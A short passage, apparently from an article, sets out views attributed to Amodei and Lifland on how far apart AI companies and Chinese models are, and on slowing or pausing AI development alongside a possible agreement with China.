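Slower development gives people more time to learn from each model, whoever is using it, but a company can't gain much time alone. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year could let a less careful competitor take the lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.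 He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
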